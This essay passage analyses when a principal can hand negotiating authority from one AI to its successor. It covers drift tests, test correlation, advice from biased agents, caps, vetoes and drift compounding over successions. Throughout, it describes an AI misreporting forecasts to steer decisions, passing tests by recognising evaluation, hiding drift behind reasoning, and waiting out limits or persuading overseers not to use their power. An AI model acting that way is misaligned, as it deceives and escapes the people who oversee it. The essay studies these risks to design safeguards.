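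LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which also includes DTBench. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. The other parts of the index have a ceiling of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). Index scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected LMCA to begin levelling off in about a year.

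An older predecessor will probably score lower than its successor, so it may be judging an advocate that understands arguments better than it does. A model shown the rubric and several rated arguments against a text can rate a new argument fairly accurately, so a third model could help the tester check that the sham cases are as well argued as the real one.

### Why consistency does not show unchanged values

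The index also includes ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with each other. For instance, a model breaks a consistency constraint if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Models generated nearly 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. A perfectly consistent model would score 100, and in August the best models scored well below that.

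Inconsistency is a useful warning. Cooper and colleagues say that people shouldn't, by default, trust a model's reasoning on a set of questions where it contradicts itself. In the 60-or-45 example, every counterpart that would accept a demand for 60 would also accept 45, so a successor that rates 60 as more likely to be accepted has made an error, whatever its values.

Consistency doesn't show whether a successor's values have drifted. A successor can be equally consistent whether it always weights the counterpart's gain at 0.4, always weights it at 0, or wants the counterpart to suffer. The predecessor might even be less consistent than a drifted successor, if the principal's real concerns are inconsistent and the predecessor has copied them faithfully.

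Making values more consistent can change them. Suppose the principal wants to be generous to small counterparts and tough with large ones, but can't say what counts as large. A successor could remove the inconsistency by being generous to everyone or to no one. Bentham's Bulldog replies to a similar worry that if rationality requires coherent values, people should welcome the pressure towards coherence, and if it doesn't, an AI that is good at philosophy will see nothing especially important about coherence and won't insist on it. That reply assumes the AI's attitude to coherence comes from good philosophy. If developers reward a model for consistency, it may make the principal's values more consistent whether or not it has a good reason to.

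### Should reflective AIs decide for us?

The procedure so far requires the successor to persuade its predecessor. Bentham's Bulldog would eventually go further and hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values through moral argument. He expects such AIs to be more virtuous and intelligent than people and to decide faster. First, he wants strong evidence that they aren't secretly pursuing other aims, that they are good at philosophy, and that their preferences are stable but still respond to reasons. He also wants them to have made good decisions when less was at stake, such as in running a company. He doesn't think current AIs are coherent enough for this.

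His main reason is how much could depend on getting ethics right. *Totalism* judges a population by its total welfare, so it could favour a vast number of barely happy lives. *Critical-level* theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above some level, so they could judge the same world to be bad. He doubts that people would act on an uncomfortable answer from an AI. But the example is also a reason for caution, because if small differences in how an AI reflects could lead it to either theory, it could waste almost everything by the standards of the right one.

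Some critics object to relying on judgment that nobody can inspect. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* describes wisdom as a kind of intuition whose conclusions are easy to state but hard to justify. Similarly, AlphaGo has a network that suggests strong Go moves without giving reasons for them. The essay recommends that early advanced AIs give careful reasoning that people can check, and leave intuitive judgments to people until there is much more reason to trust the AIs.

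Bentham's Bulldog accepts a period in which people decide with AI advice, but thinks it should end, because giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve Carlsen's play. This argument is strong where the expert has a record of success, and the beginner knows that Carlsen wins. But there is no agreed score for moral judgment, or for the starting attitudes that DiGiovanni worried about.

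Dai warns that people can be swayed by plausible philosophical arguments, and that even AI assistance may not easily fix this flaw. Dai adds that people tend to overestimate their own philosophical ability. On a Forethought podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people could recognize an AI that was better at philosophy than any human. Adelstein proposes training AIs with different rules of reasoning and seeing whether they converge. He has also suggested requiring leading AIs from different companies to agree before they receive power. As with decision theory, though, systems that learned from the same texts may agree for that reason alone.

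Others fear losing human control. Bentham's Bulldog replies that over long periods, human values will either change a great deal or stay the same because someone has locked them in, which he thinks would be worse, so drift is not a special disadvantage of handing over to AI. But his argument concerns centuries or longer, and a principal's values are unlikely to change much before a bargain next month. He also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, which a final bargain is not.

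### Learning and becoming

Torges raises a different objection that applies even to an honest and capable AI. He distinguishes *learning* (forming more accurate beliefs) from *becoming* (changing what you value and how you decide). AI can greatly speed up learning, and he expects people to defer to it on factual questions as it repeatedly proves right. But becoming takes experience and practice, and it happens on the timescale of a human life.

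Suppose an AI simulates your future reflection and reports that you would come to value a particular crystal structure above everything else. The report doesn't make you value the crystal now. You could hand your decisions to the AI, but you would still have to choose whether it should serve your present values, serve the values you would come to have, or follow the moral facts, if there are any. A prediction that you will agree doesn't help either, because either you would have agreed anyway or hearing the prediction makes you agree.

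The best reply from Bentham's Bulldog is that what you would want after reflection gives you a reason now. If you would refuse a drink if you learned it was poisoned, you already have a reason not to drink it. The example is persuasive, but it involves a missing fact, so on Torges's distinction it is a case of learning. The example would count against Torges more directly if there were moral facts that anyone who understood them would be moved to follow. Torges allows for this possibility but considers it a narrow case. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog also argues that something like the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices, need not take long once AI can do most of the thinking.

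Torges's view also has a drawback. An offer may lapse long before the principal has lived through the change that the successor recommends. Refusing to act on any value the principal doesn't yet hold is also a choice, and it brings its own losses.

The distinction still suggests how to divide the work before a bargain. If the successor names 45 because it has learned that counterparts retaliate, the principal can rely on it once the evidence holds up. If the successor names 45 because it thinks the counterpart's gain deserves a weight of 0.4, copies of the predecessor might accept that reasoning. Their acceptance indicates what the principal might come to think, but the principal doesn't have to agree. Before the deadline, the principal can consider whether the weight is right while the successor continues to study the counterpart.

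## Combining the results and choosing how much to hand over

The forecasting tests help the principal estimate *G*, its gain if the successor's values have held, and the other tests help it estimate the chance of harmful drift. With the earlier figures, handing over is worthwhile only if that chance is below 12.5%. Poorer forecasts lower the limit. If the successor's standard error is 10 units instead of 5, for example, the limit falls to about 7.8%.

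### Independent tests and a common cause

Suppose the principal starts with a 40% chance of harmful drift and runs three tests. A sound successor passes each test 95% of the time, and a drifted one passes 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, a drifted successor that has passed one is no more likely than any other drifted successor to pass the next. A sound successor then passes all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, and a drifted one with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. After three passes, the chance of drift is

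0.4 × 0.027 / (0.4 × 0.027 + 0.6 × 0.857) ≈ 2.1%.

Now suppose a quarter of drifted successors pass every test for one common reason, such as recognising when someone is testing them. To keep the overall pass rate at 30%, the other three quarters must pass each test only one time in 15. A drifted successor then passes all three tests about 25% of the time, and the chance of drift after three passes is 16.3%. This is above the 12.5% limit, while the earlier figure, calculated without a common reason for passing, was well within it. Each test looks equally good by itself in both cases.

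| Tests passed | Chance of drift if the tests are independent | Chance of drift if a quarter of drifted systems always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 17.0% |

In the last column, the chance of drift rises slightly after the successor passes the second test, because sound successors sometimes fail by accident and drifted ones with the common advantage never do. A successor that passed two of the three tests and failed the other would have only a 4.4% chance of drift. The principal shouldn't make it a rule to trust a successor more for failing one test, since a successor that knew the rule could fail one on purpose.

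A test that the common reason doesn't affect is much more useful than another similar test. If it had the same pass rates of 95% and 30%, a pass would lower the chance of drift from 16.3% to 5.8%. Even if 60% of drifted successors passed it, a pass would lower the chance to 10.9%, which is within the limit.

The tester can estimate how much the tests overlap by training drift into copies of the successor and giving each copy all three tests. About one of 40 drifted copies should pass all three if the tests are independent, and about ten if a quarter of the copies have an advantage that helps on every test. The principal misses the 12.5% limit once that share is above about 18%. Planted drift may be easier to detect than drift that arose by accident, so the true share could be higher than the estimate.

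### Why a drifted successor might pass everything

A common cause doesn't require deception. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan trained copies of a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. He asked the copies questions about expanding their own resources or access beyond what a task needed. When the copies reasoned before answering, the one trained on 75% harmful advice gave the aligned answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than one trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. Without reasoning, the gap was 30.4 points. The copy trained on 75% harmful advice also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

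The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so as far as Kaplan could tell, it wasn't planning to misbehave and then hiding it. In another experiment, about four fifths of the drift didn't show when the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering. Any number of tests could therefore have passed this copy because they let it reason first. If a principal might later shorten the successor's reasoning to save time, the tester should run the goal tests both with and without reasoning.

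Measurements of the model's internals moved steadily with the share of harmful advice, so they would have detected the change even with reasoning on. But training on correct advice alone also moved the internal measure of power-seeking, and the harmful content added only about half as much further movement. A tester who treated every movement as drift would reject many sound successors. Kaplan avoided this by comparing each copy with one trained on harmless advice. He deliberately trained two small models, so the size of the effect may differ in a large successor.

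Recognising a test is another possible common cause. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it knows someone is testing it, or badly because it thinks actions in a simulation have no consequences. An outside evaluator once declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models and found that a simple readout of each model's hidden states could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it knew about the test, and the readout barely predicted which responses would contain one. A principal who finds no mention of testing in a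 successor's reasoning therefore can't assume that the successor was unaware of it. But a model can also represent the difference without acting on it. Kaplan found no less drift in answers to the questions in his study that looked most like tests than in answers to the others.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show why common causes of failure matter using an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated. They also compared seven methods of aligning AI against seven conditions that could make a method fail. The three methods that are easiest to adopt shared almost all of these conditions, partly because they build on the same standard training process. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it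 covers training methods, not tests. Still, their advice to often prefer a less reliable method if its failures are less correlated with those of the others applies equally to tests.

### Advice from a biased successor

A principal who still sees a 16.3% chance that the successor's values have drifted can still use its forecasts. In the 60-or-45 example, the principal could ask the successor only for the probability that a demand for 60 will succeed, and demand 60 whenever the answer is above 0.7125.

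A biased adviser can misreport its forecast to get the decision it prefers. A successor that counts the counterpart's gain at 0.4 of its own prefers a demand of 45 unless the chance is above 0.8375. If it believes the chance is 0.8, it can report 0.7 and get that demand. Good calibration in earlier tests doesn't rule this out, because the successor may have had nothing to gain from misreporting then. If the principal knows about the bias, it will discount the report, and the successor can then credibly communicate only whether the chance is above or below 0.8375.

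This is a case of a general result in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). When a better-informed adviser has different preferences from the decision maker, it in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the best demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80. The successor knows it exactly, and the principal knows that the successor wants 6 units more. If the principal believed exact reports, the successor would always add 6. The most informative report the principal can rely on is whether the best demand is below or above 38. The principal then names 29 or 59, the middle of the reported range. When the best demand is exactly 38, the successor wants 44, which is 15 units from both. It therefore prefers 29 when the best demand is lower and 59 when it is higher, so it doesn't gain from misreporting.

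With this advice, the principal's expected squared miss is 111. If it ignored the successor and always named 50, the figure would be 300. If it gave the successor full authority, the figure would be 36, because every demand would be 6 units too high. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control. The loss from vague advice explains Dessein's finding that full authority is better when the conflict of interest is small.

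Drift is different because the principal doesn't know how large the bias is. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) found that when an expert's bias is uncertain, it can be better to keep control and ask for advice. *Accept or reject* cites a similar result from 2000 by the economist Marco Ottaviani.

### Limiting the range of demands

Suppose the best demand still lies between 20 and 80, but there is a 16.3% chance that the successor wants 40 units too much, and otherwise it shares the principal's values. If the successor has full authority, the expected squared miss is about 261. If the principal caps demands at 63, it falls to about 98. The cap prevents a loyal successor from making the best demand when it is above 63, but a drifted successor does much less harm.

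The ceiling also lets the principal accept more risk. Compared with always naming 50, full authority is better only if the chance of drift is below about 19%. With the ceiling, handing over is better as long as the chance is below about 63%. (The first limit is higher than 12.5% because always naming 50 is a worse alternative than using the predecessor's forecast.)

The principal can get about the same result from advice alone by following recommendations up to 63 and demanding 63 whenever the successor recommends more. A recommendation above 63 might come from a loyal successor that has found a weak counterpart, or from a drifted one that always asks for too much. The best demand, averaged over both possibilities, is about 63, so the principal has no reason to go higher. Advice can therefore beat full authority when the principal is unsure how biased the successor is.

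An upper limit on demands doesn't protect against a successor that has come to demand too little, such as one that dislikes conflict, so the principal also needs a lower limit. Either limit may exclude agreements that the predecessor never imagined, which could be part of the reason for wanting a wiser successor. The principal could make an exception for new kinds of agreement and review each one itself.

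### Partial authority, vetoes and time limits

A principal could also hand over only some types of decision, as Herrmann and colleagues' results suggest. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, adds that giving an agent control of one activity can change the quality of its advice about another. The advice can improve if the activities are complements, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a principal might let the successor decide how to verify a counterpart's promises but keep the decision about how much to stake on them. Sharing control makes the advice worse if the activities are substitutes, meaning that doing more of one makes the other less valuable.

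The principal could also let the successor choose but give the predecessor a veto. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For example, a predecessor that thinks 60 has a 0.8 chance of success would veto a demand for 45 even if the successor was right to make it. But Marino, in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto is better than full delegation if it deters the agent from making bad proposals that the agent would otherwise carry out, and if such proposals are likely enough. The principal might therefore let the predecessor veto demands that break a rule in the record, such as one against inventing alternative offers, but not demands that it merely expects to have a lower payoff.

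Time limits are hard to use well because the party they bind can wait for them to expire. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. One idea is for it to place valuable resources with a third party and lose them if it breaks the promise. But if it gets the resources back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to attack. A counterpart has the same reason to doubt a successor's commitment that lapses next year. The principal also has reason to worry, because a drifted successor can behave well until the limits on its authority expire.

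Patell and Guest suggest two ways to reduce the problem. One is to start counting the time only once AI reaches a certain level of capability, so that the other side knows how long it has to protect itself. The other is to indefinitely hold something that its owner can still use, such as computer chips in another country that the owner operates remotely. In a bargain, the successor could similarly pledge an asset that it needs to keep operating.

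They also describe a *type shift* problem, in which a promise that would be believable from an actor with fixed aims may not be believable if those aims could change. The principal can therefore lose a good agreement over possible drift even if none has occurred, because the counterpart also has to trust the successor. The principal could share the test results with the counterpart, but some of them would help the counterpart predict and exploit the successor.

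| Arrangement | Credibility with the counterpart | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The successor gives forecasts only | Depends on the principal, which makes every commitment | Slow, since the principal decides on every offer |
| Authority within a floor and a ceiling | High within the limits | Fast, except for offers outside them |
| Authority over some types of decision | High for those types, if the counterpart knows which they are | Fast for those types |
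| Authority with a veto | Low until the predecessor has approved the agreement | One review for each agreement |
| Authority or commitments that lapse | Falls as the end date approaches | Fast until the end date |
| Full authority | Highest, if the counterpart trusts the successor's values | Fastest |

Speed matters most when an offer could expire or a counterpart could commit first. If the counterpart will wait for a review, the principal loses little by restricting the successor. If the principal has only minutes to respond, it should set minimum and maximum terms in advance and let the successor act within them, because a successor limited to advice or subject to a veto might miss the deal.

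### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Researchers have proposed several standards for when to hand work over from people to AI. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer described two conditions under which handing safety work to AI agents would make that work safer. First, the agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task. Second, they must be more trustworthy, which requires their behaviour in tests to be a good guide to their behaviour on the task. Clymer expects the second condition to be harder to verify.

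The standard for a successor is relative to human overseers, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. A tester can check an AI's capability by removing known results from its training data and seeing whether it can rediscover them. The tester could test the successor in the same way on past bargains whose outcomes it has never seen.

Clymer also worries that one cause could make many agents fail at once. If the agents are all copies of each other, a single persuasive idea could change the values of every copy, leaving none to object. He therefore wants the agents' failures to be no more correlated than human failures are. By this reasoning, another copy of the successor is a poor choice to check the successor's demands. The predecessor is a better choice if it is different enough from the successor, and a system from another developer may be better still.

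Ryan Greenblatt's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026) sets a longer-term standard. He hopes people can build AIs in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough to make later AIs better in all three respects. The first AIs in the basin could have flaws, because later ones would correct them. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how hard it is to reach. He also assumes that other work has already ruled out AIs that scheme against their developers and other problems that would make behavioural tests very misleading, which a principal still worried about a common cause can't assume.

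Greenblatt recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. A principal with several possible successors could likewise choose the least capable one that forecasts well enough. Greenblatt also wants people to keep control of long-term decisions that depend heavily on values, which could include a final bargain over how to divide resources.

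Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. You hand over trust when an AI could seriously harm you if it chose to. You hand over decisions when it chooses for you, either formally or because you approve whatever it recommends. A company board might trust a candidate for chief executive to be honest and follow orders, but still reject them because their values or attitude to risk differ from the board's. Similarly, a principal could trust a successor not to deceive it, but still not want the successor to choose between 60 and 45.

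The distinction helps explain what the partial arrangements protect. A ceiling limits the harm the successor can do, so the principal hands over less trust. Asking only for forecasts keeps the decision with the principal, at least formally. But if the principal can't evaluate the forecasts and always acts on them, it has handed over the decision in practice. The principal can check for this by occasionally giving the successor's report to someone who hasn't seen the successor's recommendation and asking which demand they would choose.

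Critics of the distinction say both kinds of handover are matters of degree, and that it would be clearer to describe how much oversight remains and how many independent systems share power. Greenblatt also disagrees with Kokotajlo's rule of thumb that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs. He thinks handing over trust could be right despite a serious chance of scheming if the alternatives are worse. The 12.5% limit follows the same logic, because it is based on how badly the predecessor would do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect powerful actors to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. A principal in a negotiation could make the second mistake by insisting on approving every offer long after its approvals have become a formality.

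### Drift over many successions

A successor may design its own successor, and so on. Suppose each of ten successions has a 3% chance of introducing drift that nobody detects. If no system repairs earlier errors, the chance that the tenth successor has drifted is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The chance passes 12.5% at the fifth succession. Keeping it below 12.5% for all ten would require a risk of no more than about 1.3% per succession.

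If the basin is real, later systems should repair some of the drift they inherit or make new drift less likely. The figures below show how much this matters.

| What happens at each later succession | Chance that the tenth successor has drifted |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 26% |
| A drifted line has a 25% chance of repair | 10% |
| A drifted line has a 50% chance of repair | 6% |
| New drift becomes half as likely each time | 6% |
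| New drift becomes a fifth more likely each time | 56% |

Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but goes over the edge after a large one. He doesn't know whether real AI systems behave this way. A successor that no longer accepts the principal's standards has no reason to correct the drift. It may also test the next system with the same methods that failed to detect its own drift, and miss the problem again. The chances of correction are therefore probably highest for small mistakes and lowest for the changes that would do the most harm.

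Even reliable repair can't undo a final bargain that a drifted system has already made, so the principal also has to choose which successor should make it. With the earlier figures, the first successor has a standard error of 5 and a 3% chance of a 40-unit drift, so its expected squared miss is 25 + 0.03 × 1,600 = 73. Without repair, the risk of drift compounds. Even if later successors forecast perfectly, the expected squared miss would be about 95 for the second and 420 for the tenth, much worse than the predecessor's 225. With a 50% chance of repair at each succession, the tenth successor's would still be about 91, above the first successor's 73.

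Patell and Guest describe a proposal to prevent drift from accumulating. Each system would help build its successor only if the successor kept a certain guarantee, which would include this rule about building successors. Their guarantee would be never to help threaten another country's survival. For a bargaining system, it might be never to make certain threats. They think it would be extremely difficult to make such behaviour persist across many generations of AI. They also warn that the method would suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for safety, and that it could lock in a badly chosen or malicious principle.

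Suppose a guarantee reduces the risk of new drift from 3% to 0.5% per succession, but has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake that nobody can later correct. Over ten successions, the chance of drift or a locked-in mistake is 1 − 0.9 × 0.995¹⁰, or about 14%. That is better than 26% with no repair, but worse than 6% with a 50% chance of repair. A principal that expects later systems to correct errors should therefore be reluctant to fix its values permanently. It could instead require every successor to preserve the record and the principal's power to amend it. A drifted successor might still defeat this requirement by persuading the principal never to use that power.
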